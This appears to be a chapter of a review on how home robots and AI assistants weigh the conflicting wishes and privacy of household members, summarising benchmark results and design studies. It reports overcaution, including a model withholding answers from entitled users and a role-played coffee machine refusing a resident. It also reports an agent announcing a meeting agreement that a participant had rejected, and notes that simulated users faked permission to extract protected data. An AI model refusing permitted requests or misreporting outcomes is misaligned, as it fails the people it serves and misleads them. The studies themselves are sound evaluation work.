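The closest human comparison is the survey that supplied the ten norms, *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about 15 situations involving a domestic robot. Participants rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers varied details at random, so some people read about a fire and others about a burst pipe. These are average ratings from four of the six situations they report.

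| Situation | Robot's action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Somebody asks for an opinion on an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
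| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

People's priorities changed with the circumstances. Participants were more willing to let the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese participants wanted it to be tactful with its owner and the owner's friends about their clothes, but honest with strangers. A single score for privacy or honesty averages over these differences. A robot could rank privacy low overall and still knock on bathroom doors whenever it should, so it would be better to test whether its choices change in the same situations as people's.

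Nationality is a poor guide to what a particular family wants. Country accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people rated entering the bathroom at once. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen American would favour it more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the countries. The exception was doing nothing about the allergy, where country accounted for 39% of the variation. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because food allergies are less common in Asia and people take them less seriously there. The Chinese participants were also almost ten years younger on average and more often women, which may explain some of the differences.

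Everyone in the survey answered as the robot's owner. In both countries, the favourite response to the allergy was to tell the owner quietly, but nobody rated the options as the guest who was about to eat the dish. When the robot had witnessed an accident, participants rated giving evidence only if the owner told it to (5.40) above always telling the truth (4.71). Two of the ten norms are defined in terms of the owner. "Command" means following the owner's commands, and "loyalty" means maximising the owner's interests. RobotValues uses the same definitions, which do not specify what a robot should do when its owner is only one of several people in the home.

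### When the household asks for something else

In their second test, Han and colleagues told each model which norm to prioritise and checked whether the model chose an action that served that norm. They separated cases where the requested norm matched the model's usual choice from cases where the two conflicted.

| Requested norm | Accuracy across the ten models | Accuracy of random choice |
|---|---|---|
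| Matches the default choice | 65.3–79.7% | 34.6–35.7% |
| Conflicts with the default choice | 13.4–24.6% | 20.1–20.4% |

When the request conflicted with the model's default, six of the ten models did worse than random choice. If Leila's family asked a robot running one of these models to put privacy first, and its default was to put safety first, the request would fail about four times in five. A robot constitution that ranked privacy first would probably help little either, if the model treated the written rule as it treated these requests.

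The requests may still have had some effect. A model that always repeated its default would score 100% in the first row of the table and 0% in the second. But the models' choices varied between runs, so some of the correct answers in conflicting cases may have been luck.

One possible explanation is that the models could not tell which action served the requested norm. To check this, the researchers asked them to name the norm behind each action. Models that answered correctly followed the request more often, but their accuracy in conflicting cases was still only 15.9–29.3%. Accuracy in these cases was slightly higher, at 15.9–31.2%, when the prompt named a detailed value from the scene instead of a broad norm. This small gain is hard to interpret because fewer actions serve a detailed value, so random choice would probably also score lower on this version.

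Further training helped far more. After training on 70% of the scenes, a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was tested on scenes it had not seen, and its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 17.96% to 77.80%. Even a small model can therefore learn to follow such requests, and the original failures probably came from what developers had trained the models to do.

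However, the new scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the model may have partly learned how that generator labels actions. On a separate test, in which models chose between replies to users' questions, the same training raised accuracy from 47.98% to 53.50%. That smaller gain may be closer to what a family would notice in a real home.

Training a robot to follow requests also gives more power to whoever writes them. If Leila's father controls the prompt and asks for loyalty to the owner, the trained robot should ignore Leila's wish for privacy more reliably than the original robot, which would have served both of them about equally badly.

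RobotValues mainly tests whether a robot can put privacy ahead of tidiness, and much less whether it can put Leila's privacy ahead of her father's curiosity. Only one person is visible in 60.9% of the images, and the instructions always name a value and never a person.

The ten models are also small, most with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose them because roboticists use them, and left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They considered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, but it was too expensive and slow to run on all the images. A robot that relied on a much larger model might follow instructions far better.

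### Larger models with several users

Text-only tests suggest that present models might act on a household's priorities. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models tasks in which several people make requests at once. These included leading models from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3.

Developers usually train chat models on conversations with a single user. When several people talk to the model, the software typically puts all their words into one message and labels each part with a name, so the model can tell the speakers apart only by these labels. At home, a son could write that his mother said he may stay up, and the model would have to attribute that claim to him rather than to her.

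Yang and colleagues describe the model's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*a*),

where *U* measures how well the action serves each person and *w* is that person's priority. The model may choose only actions that respect the rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. It is an aggregation rule with limits on what it can choose.

In the first task, a chief executive might tell an assistant to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue. Each person has an authority level, and the model must decide which instructions to accept and then carry them out. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for accepting the right ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. The models still carried out instructions less accurately when requests conflicted than when they were compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2%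 to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

These scores are much higher than those on RobotValues, so not every model ignores priorities that conflict with its defaults. But the two studies differ in their tasks as well as in the size of their models. Yang and colleagues gave the models an explicit ranking of people, while the robot models received the name of a value and had to work out from a picture which action served it. Neither study shows how a large model with a camera would act in a home.

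A newer model can also be worse at following the priorities it is given. On the same task, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.9. Some of the drop may reflect formatting, since answers in the wrong format got no credit. Whatever the cause, an update to a newer model could make a household assistant stop following the family's agreement.

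Organising a meeting was harder than following a hierarchy. The model had to ask several people when they were free and find a time that suited everyone who had to attend. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. It did worse when people revealed their availability gradually (75.0%) than when they gave it all at once (85.2%). Planning a family dinner could be difficult for the same reason if a daughter mentioned her football practice only when asked. An older model, Llama 3 70B, announced an agreement even though one participant had said the time was impossible.

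All these scenarios are set in workplaces, and DeepSeek-V3 plays the users. An office usually has a chain of command, but many families have none, or have one that covers only some decisions. Yang and colleagues set the priorities themselves, and stress that their hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation. In real use, they want authority to come from ownership, delegation or consent, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A model that always put Leila's father above Leila would do well on the benchmark's first task, but Leila would have good reason to complain.

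### Keeping one member's confidence from another

A shared assistant also learns things from one person that it should not tell another. Yang and colleagues tested how models handle protected information such as salaries, which a personnel director may see but an engineer may not. Some simulated users pretended to have permission. The privacy score measures how well a model avoids unauthorised disclosures, and the utility score measures how helpful it remains to people entitled to an answer.

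| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing it should have protected, but it often failed to answer people who were entitled to an answer. Such an assistant would keep Leila's secrets but might also refuse to tell her mother the time of Leila's dental appointment. A model can do well on both measures, as GLM-5.3 did.

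The scores also depend on how long the conversation lasts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. Across the models, the decline was usually steepest in the first six rounds and then levelled off. This matters in a home, where a family uses its assistant for years and a curious relative can repeatedly try to get private information. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. But their experiments with such checks had mixed results, and they warn that filtering requests may not be enough.

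Memory makes confidences harder to protect because an assistant can repeat something months after hearing it. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants whose memory several people share, in medical, office, educational and household settings. Its 91 long episodes include 2,218 hidden checks on whether the assistant remembers useful information, withholds information from people who should not have it, and forgets what it has been asked to delete. In one kind of failure, an assistant correctly recalls a diagnosis but tells it to a family member who was not supposed to know. The results indicate that current memory systems "remain far from reliable deployment" in such shared settings.

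Some facts are harder to classify as private or not than a diagnosis, because people differ on whether to share them. Leila's brother may be happy for everybody to know his exam results, while Leila wants only her mother to know hers. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) takes its privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same type of information can be private for one user and not for another. The researchers hide private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, which an AI agent may open during an unrelated task. They check whether the facts end up in that user's stored memory or in somebody else's.

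Hasan and Vesal (2026), in *AIM*, propose a memory system that keeps private and shared information separate for many users, along with a dataset for testing it. A household version would need to let people move information between private and shared memory. For example, Leila might keep a job interview private until she gets the job, then want the whole family to know.

Even perfect separation would not prevent every leak, because an assistant can reveal a secret without repeating it. Suppose Leila sees a counsellor on Thursdays and has told only the assistant. If her father asks it to book a family outing on a Thursday and it replies that it cannot discuss Leila's schedule, he learns that her schedule includes something private. If it suggests Friday without giving a reason, he probably learns less, but the assistant has still used what she told it to plan the outing. Under contextual integrity,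 Leila would have to decide whether that use fits the terms on which she shared the information.

### A model built to mediate at home

Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, built an assistant for households whose members have different needs. Their Plural Voices Model is meant to mediate between children, older people, neurodivergent people (such as those with autism or ADHD) and other adults. It uses a single language model, Agora-4B, for everyone, whereas other designs give each person a separate model. They made Agora-4B by training Qwen3 4B further on conversations about subjects such as mental health, elder care and moral dilemmas. They also generated more than 100,000 artificial household requests, 70% of which involved several people asking at the same time.

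In February 2025, 12 people took part in a two-hour online workshop: three children, three adults over 65, three people with ADHD and three other adults. They discussed conflicts, tried prototypes in separate groups and voted on which features mattered most. The children wanted the assistant to take turns fairly. The researchers report that 75% of the neurodivergent and older users asked for slower speech and visual cues. The workshop had six such people, and 75% of six is 4.5, so the figure must include other participants or be wrong.

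The participants' complaints are more useful than the percentages. One man said that when everybody asked at once, the assistant always answered his wife first. One older adult did not know why it had helped a grandson with his game before dealing with a medication reminder. A child asked about something private, and the assistant read the answer aloud in front of everyone.

The resulting app recognises people by voice and lets them choose how much it may do without asking. At 9 pm each day it sends parents a report on their children's use, and it alerts them immediately about subjects such as self-harm and drugs. The alerts may protect a child in danger, but a child who was embarrassed when an assistant answered aloud may also dislike having a report sent to her parents.

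The results do not establish that the model mediates well. In the abstract, Chandra and Navneet give it 90% for fairness, compared with 85% for a system of several models. In the introduction, they give 82% and 61% for "fairness mediation". The model broke safety rules in 0% of responses according to the abstract, compared with 7% for the other system, but the introduction gives 1.5% and 4.2%. The two sets of figures may come from different tests, but the paper does not explain the difference.

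Its detailed scores are less impressive than either set. Agora-4B scored 85.27 out of 100 overall, compared with 84.83 for the ordinary Qwen3 model it was made from. On adapting to different users, the project's purpose, Agora-4B scored lower than Qwen3, at 81.75 to 83.15. Another language model assigned these scores, and when its output was missing or unusable, a deliberately generous formula was used instead. The formula's minimum score for trust and safety was 60. Handling several people at once counted for only 8% of the total.

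The researchers also tried the app with 36 people from three families, who rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average. In one test, four members of a family made conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted to play something noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the television, lights and music off. According to Chandra and Navneet, Agora-4B gave each of them an empathetic and reasonable reply, while the models in the rival system often produced nonsense. But one of those models was built to complete computer code and another to detect harmful content, so neither was well suited to resolving a family disagreement.

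A kind reply to each person is also easier to produce than a decision they can all accept. A useful test would record whether the music in that house was on or off, who had to give way, and whether the same person gave way the next night. The participants had already suggested something similar. The man whose wife always came first asked for a log of whom the assistant helped first, and the older adult wanted it to explain why a game had come before the medication.

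## Should the system settle household disagreements or leave them open?

An assistant that acted as well as replied would have ended that midnight argument by switching the music off or leaving it on. Some of the technologies that Taiwanese families designed for Hong and colleagues were meant to end arguments in this way.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Tyler Thomas, the father who wanted "no communication", had already linked his window sensors, fans, lights and air conditioning so that one action set off another. Other fathers proposed lights that respond to movement, remote shut-off, and single commands for the whole home. If a device turns itself off when it detects an empty room, nobody has to confront a relative about wasting electricity.

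Samantha Jones's husband liked the air conditioning too cold for the children, and she had spent years telling him and others so. She imagined a central control that would keep the temperature within an acceptable range, while her son Noah imagined a robot that would adjust the air conditioner when needed. When she asked Noah whether a robot would work better than her reminders, he said yes, "because it is not a person." Samantha took him to mean that a robot doesn't nag. In the Lee family, Abigail designed a watch that would remind her every 20 minutes that she was still in the shower and scream if she stayed there.

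These wishes deserve some weight. Unlike a beep, a parent's reminder brings to mind all the earlier ones. Automated reminders would also mainly relieve mothers, who do most of the reminding. Samantha's design shows that automation need not favour whoever bought the equipment. A fixed temperature range would limit her husband as well, whereas at present he can choose 22°C in a few seconds and she has to persuade him to change it back.

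But somebody has to choose the range. If Samantha sets it at 25 to 27°C, her husband will be too hot, and he can object only to the robot. The machine moves the disagreement from every evening to the day when somebody writes the rule. That could still be an improvement if everyone takes part in writing it.

Nicole Clark asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought a family first had to agree on when to use the air conditioner, what temperature was comfortable and whether children could decide for their own rooms, and that somebody would always have to compromise. Even one father who was a smart-home enthusiast admitted that lighting depends too much on context to automate reliably. A child needs different light for studying, playing, sleeping and waking up scared, and a motion sensor cannot distinguish between these.

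Other participants wanted help with the argument itself, or a way to take part in it. Seven mothers proposed a single screen for viewing or managing appliances across the home. Ashley Smith sketched an app that would show how much electricity each appliance used, because she and Brandon disagreed about whether his many devices had raised their bill. Henry Lee, tired of giving commands for everyone else, wanted the voice assistant to recognise ten voices instead of two.

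### A coffee machine that refuses

Cila and colleagues explored what it might feel like to live with devices that insist on their own values. In a single session of about eight hours, two design researchers and a philosopher of technology guided four professional actors, who took turns playing a resident and her devices. A smartwatch stood for health and productivity, a thermostat for sustainability, a camera for security, a flowerpot for the welfare of its plant, and a coffee machine for health and wellbeing.

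The actors first answered interview questions in character, which helped establish what each device could sense. The thermostat, for example, could measure temperature but not detect a draught. The actors then improvised scenes from six short situations, trying out different reactions, and discussed each scene with the researchers afterwards.

In one scene, the resident comes in from the snow in April and asks for a third cup of coffee. The actor playing the machine refuses because she had earlier set a limit of two. She explains that today is exceptional, gets the same answer, and ends up shouting. The actor playing the resident said later that going without coffee had bothered her less than having no way to negotiate. In a version where she got the third cup, the smartwatch started beeping about her heart rate. "You win one battle, and another starts immediately," she said.

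Letting the devices settle conflicts themselves worked no better. In a scene where the resident was out, the thermostat kept closing the curtain and the flowerpot kept opening it until the curtain broke. In another, the resident moved the plant twice to find it a sunny spot and bargained with the camera over a half-open curtain. He satisfied every device, but was no longer sure that he was happy or that the place still felt like his home.

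The actors gladly gave up control in situations such as a coffee machine left on, a burglary while the resident was away, or a diabetic emergency. Each time, the resident was absent, forgetful or too ill to act, and would have wanted the result the system aimed for.

Cila and colleagues draw three proposals from the session. They want designers to move from value alignment to *value transparency*, which means telling people which values a product's designers considered and how well it realises them, both before they buy it and while they live with it. A system could explain that the plant will die without light and ask whether the resident accepts that, instead of simply opening the curtain. The argument rests on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If comfort and sustainability are on a par, no formula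 can rank them once and for all, and the resident has to judge each case.

They also propose moving from service to *mutual care*. If a home is only a service, the customer either wins or loses every clash. The actors, however, would tolerate resistance from a device that treated them respectfully and seemed to share their aims. The last proposal is to move from autonomy to *responsiveness*, so that people and devices keep adjusting to each other and the limits on what a device may do stay open to revision.

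Transparency has the best support of the three, since the actors kept asking for reasons. Mutual care is harder to accept, because the session also showed that looking after the devices was tiring, and a thermostat can behave respectfully without caring about anyone. In a family, it matters more whether the device helps people look after each other.

All of this evidence is speculative. No household lived with such a system, and one day of acting cannot show how people would feel after a year. Cila and colleagues acknowledge that the actors may have pleaded with and threatened the devices because people were playing them. They also deliberately left out conflicts between household members. The coffee drinker had set her own limit, so the conflict in the scene is between her plans and her wishes. If her husband had set the limit, she would have been arguing with him through a machine, and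 she would have needed to know that.

They doubted in 2025 that people could yet reason with such devices. Language models can now follow an explanation about snow and a bad day, which makes it easier to grant an exception, but also easier for people to persuade the device to drop a limit altogether. One actor's neat answer was to take the extra cup off the next day's allowance.

### Disagreement as a normal part of living together

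The political theory behind contestable goods offers a stronger argument for leaving disagreements open. In her work on *agonistic pluralism*, Chantal Mouffe argues that opponents should treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies. They may fight a position but should accept the other side's right to hold it. Carl DiSalvo's *adversarial design* applies this to objects, which should encourage people to challenge the interests built into them.

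One of his examples is Usman Haque's *Natural Fuse*, a system that links plants, electrical appliances and the people who use them. Each user gets a limited amount of energy. Anyone can switch to a "selfish" mode and take more, but this leaves less for the others. The system allows selfishness but makes people face its effects on others.

Hong and colleagues apply this thinking to families. They add the sociologist Jetse Sprey's view of family life as a continuing conflict over shared resources, and Lewis Coser's argument that conflict can help a group reaffirm and revise its values. They therefore propose that the system show where household settings came from, for example whose comfort a cooling rule serves, whose concern prompted a reminder, or who overrode a setting and why. They also propose that defaults expire periodically unless the household reaffirms them.

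The two proposals help different people. With a note that Tyler had disabled the wall control, his wife would have known whom to complain to. Ashley already knew who had capped the water heater at 42°C, so a label wouldn't help her, but an expiry date would force the household to reconsider the cap.

Whether it helped her would depend on who has to renew the setting and what temperature the heater keeps in the meantime. If Brandon can renew his own cap by tapping a button every three months, nothing changes, so someone else should have to agree to it. The interim temperature, or disagreement point, matters because whoever likes it can wait. Alternating each week between the temperatures the two of them want until they agree would put equal pressure on both.

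Hong and colleagues present these as design directions and did not build or test them.

### What "human control" leaves out

*Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) borrows a standard from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and change when they do. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

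Giving orders is neither enough to meet this standard nor required by it. Somebody who speaks to a home assistant all day may have no idea why it does what it does, while a system could run by itself and still follow a person's reasons faithfully. Umbrello separates *proximal* reasons, such as the intention to warm up the room now, from *distal* ones, such as a plan to save energy. A system that obeys only the immediate request can defeat the longer-term plan, as happened with the third cup of coffee.

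The two conditions for meaningful human control do not specify whose reasons count when household members disagree. When Tyler disabled the wall control, the lights tracked his reasons exactly, and anyone could trace the result to a man who understood what he had done. If only his reasons were relevant, the lights were under meaningful human control even while his wife pressed switches by hand. If her reasons were relevant too, the lights could not have tracked both. The standard works well for detecting homes that nobody controls, but it needs a further rule to detect control by a single member.

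The tracing condition improves the proposal to label settings with a name. A schedule might have the father's name on it because he owns the account, even though the maker's software learned the schedule and he could not explain it. The label should name the maker instead, or at least state that no one in the house chose the setting.

### How families arrive at rules together

Households can sometimes reach agreement without a machine or a formal procedure. Kraemer and colleagues watched six British families work out privacy rules together, though one left early because of illness. Monique and Adam wanted to protect their small son from brands and targeted advertising, so they called their Google speaker "Doogle" in front of him. Rosa and Jaco told their neighbours that their cameras might film them. Another couple reconsidered where to put a camera because they expected the people across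 the road to dislike it facing them.

Some rules appeared only after a mistake. Tobias set up a camera so that he and his wife, Sylvie, could watch their kitten while they were out. He then sent the link to his mother, who could also see the couple in their kitchen. Sylvie objected, and when the study later offered them new devices, they chose no security cameras. Kraemer and colleagues conclude that people use rules less to create order in advance than to explain what they already consider right. If a set-up screen had asked this couple on the first day who could see the kitten, they would probably have answered carelessly, because neither had yet thought of his mother.

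This supports keeping settings open to revision, and suggests expecting only modest results from any technical procedure. Kraemer and colleagues note that people mostly did not use an earlier set of access controls. They recommend tools that help people coordinate, for example by showing when somebody uses a privileged function. However, families that already coordinate well may need such tools least.

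### Who has the time to argue?

Contestable settings could easily create more work. Suppose a home has 40 automated settings and each lapses every three months. The family would have to handle 160 renewals a year, about three a week, and give 640 answers if all four members must agree to each renewal. In many of the Taiwanese families, the mother would end up reminding the other three to answer instead of reminding them about the lights.

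The obvious remedy is to reopen only the settings people dispute. If 5 of the 40 settings are in dispute and each lapses twice a year, the family gives 40 answers instead of 640. The system could find these settings by noticing repeated corrections. If someone raises the water heater temperature before almost every shower, the default doesn't suit her, and she shouldn't have to raise the matter with the family herself. The person who benefits from a default should also be the one who has to reopen the question. Brandon would then have to ask Ashley whether the heater could stay at 42°C, whereas now she has to ask him to change it.

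This reduces the work but does not remove it. Some people would rather live with a slightly wrong temperature than discuss it again, so a good design would let them settle a matter for a year. The actors' exhaustion also suggests that a home stops being restful when every decision is open to negotiation.

### Does open argument favour the strong?

Household members do not argue as equals. One may earn the money, another may be a child of 8, and a third may argue more loudly. The pilot users Koshy and colleagues described have a further advantage because they know which compromises are technically possible.

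In one of the British families, an open discussion did not change the outcome. Rosa and Jaco's teenage daughter, Iria, wanted access to the security camera because her friends made faces at it as they passed. Her parents objected that she might delete videos. Iria replied that they were really worried because everybody in her year knew where the family lived, and Jaco more or less agreed that he was always worried. She had identified the real reason, but she still did not get access. A label on the setting would probably have given the risk of deleted videos as the reason.

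Hong and colleagues cite Jean-Jacques Rousseau's view that parents have authority because their children depend on them, and that a family that stays together after that dependence ends does so by agreement. On this view, a child's say over household settings should grow as the child approaches adulthood. An 8-year-old could have a right to an explanation, and a 17-year-old could have a right to have some decisions changed.

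Open argument can favour the strongest members of a household, but a closed system usually does too. Without open argument, the setting that remains is mostly the one the pilot user chose. Openness at least lets the others see whose choice it was. A household could also reduce the loudest member's advantage by collecting answers separately before anybody discusses them.

That reply fails when one partner is coercive. A notice that a woman has changed the heating could start a dangerous argument, and a request that both partners renew a setting gives her partner another chance to pressure her. Mouffe's theory assumes adversaries who accept each other's right to disagree, and he does not accept hers. She needs protections that work without her having to object.

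### When the record becomes surveillance

A log of who changed which setting also reveals what people were doing. If Leila turns up the heating in her room at 2:40 in the morning, her parents can see from a complete log that she was awake. Ashley's app for settling arguments about electricity has the same flaw, because a list of appliances by room and hour shows who was at home and when they went to bed.

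Kraemer and colleagues point towards a reply with the concept of *social translucence*, which they describe as "accountability with limited visibility". For example, passers-by can learn from a window sticker that a camera is filming without seeing the footage. A home system could record changes to standing rules but not everyday use. If Leila's father changes the heating schedule for the whole house, the others can see that he did it, but nobody can see that Leila warmed her own room for an hour. This also puts most of the scrutiny on the people with the most power over the system, because they change the standing rules most often.

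Leaving out names would help less, because in a couple "someone changed this" means "your partner changed this". Dropping exact times and deleting old entries from the record is safer. For the electricity dispute, a monthly total for each appliance would probably be enough to show whether Brandon's devices were to blame.

This reply still conflicts somewhat with the earlier one about work, because the system has to count corrections to detect that a default is unpopular. It could keep the count on the device and show only that the setting needs discussion. But in a small family, the others may still guess who has been correcting it.

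### Which disagreements need which treatment

These arguments favour different methods for different household decisions. Automation works best where the members want the same result but someone may forget or be unable to act. Negotiation suits reasonable disagreements where a week of the wrong choice would do little harm. A fixed protection is better where a mistake could seriously harm one person, especially if that person cannot safely object. The table applies these criteria to some familiar cases.

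| Disagreement | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stove that somebody forgot to turn off | Automation | Everyone wants it off, and waiting is dangerous |
| Lights in an empty room | Automation after a delay | The family shares the aim, and the delay gives a child time to remember |
| The length of showers | An automatic reminder, with a limit the family discusses | A beep causes less friction than a parent, but the limit is open to dispute |
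| The temperature of a shared room | Negotiation, with a default that lapses | Both sides have a fair claim, and they can easily reverse a mistake |
| Secretly disabling another adult's controls | Fixed protection | She cannot contest what she does not know about |
| A camera in a teenager's bedroom | Fixed protection | The harm falls on one person, whom the others could outvote |

Lights can still be a hard case. Most families agree that lights should be off in empty rooms, but a lamp left on at night can look wasteful even though a frightened child needs it. Automated lighting therefore needs an exception that the child can use without asking anybody.

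A water heater could belong in two of these groups. In a home with a toddler, a maximum temperature protects against scalds, and nobody should be able to remove it during an argument about comfort. Brandon capped his heater at 42°C to avoid waste, so that limit should be open to negotiation with Ashley. The two caps could look identical in an app. If the app also showed the reason for the cap, the couple would know whether they were arguing about safety or thrift, provided Brandon could not relabel his preference as a safety rule. To prevent that, the maker would have to define a few protections itself, explain them publicly, and leave the rest for the household to negotiate.
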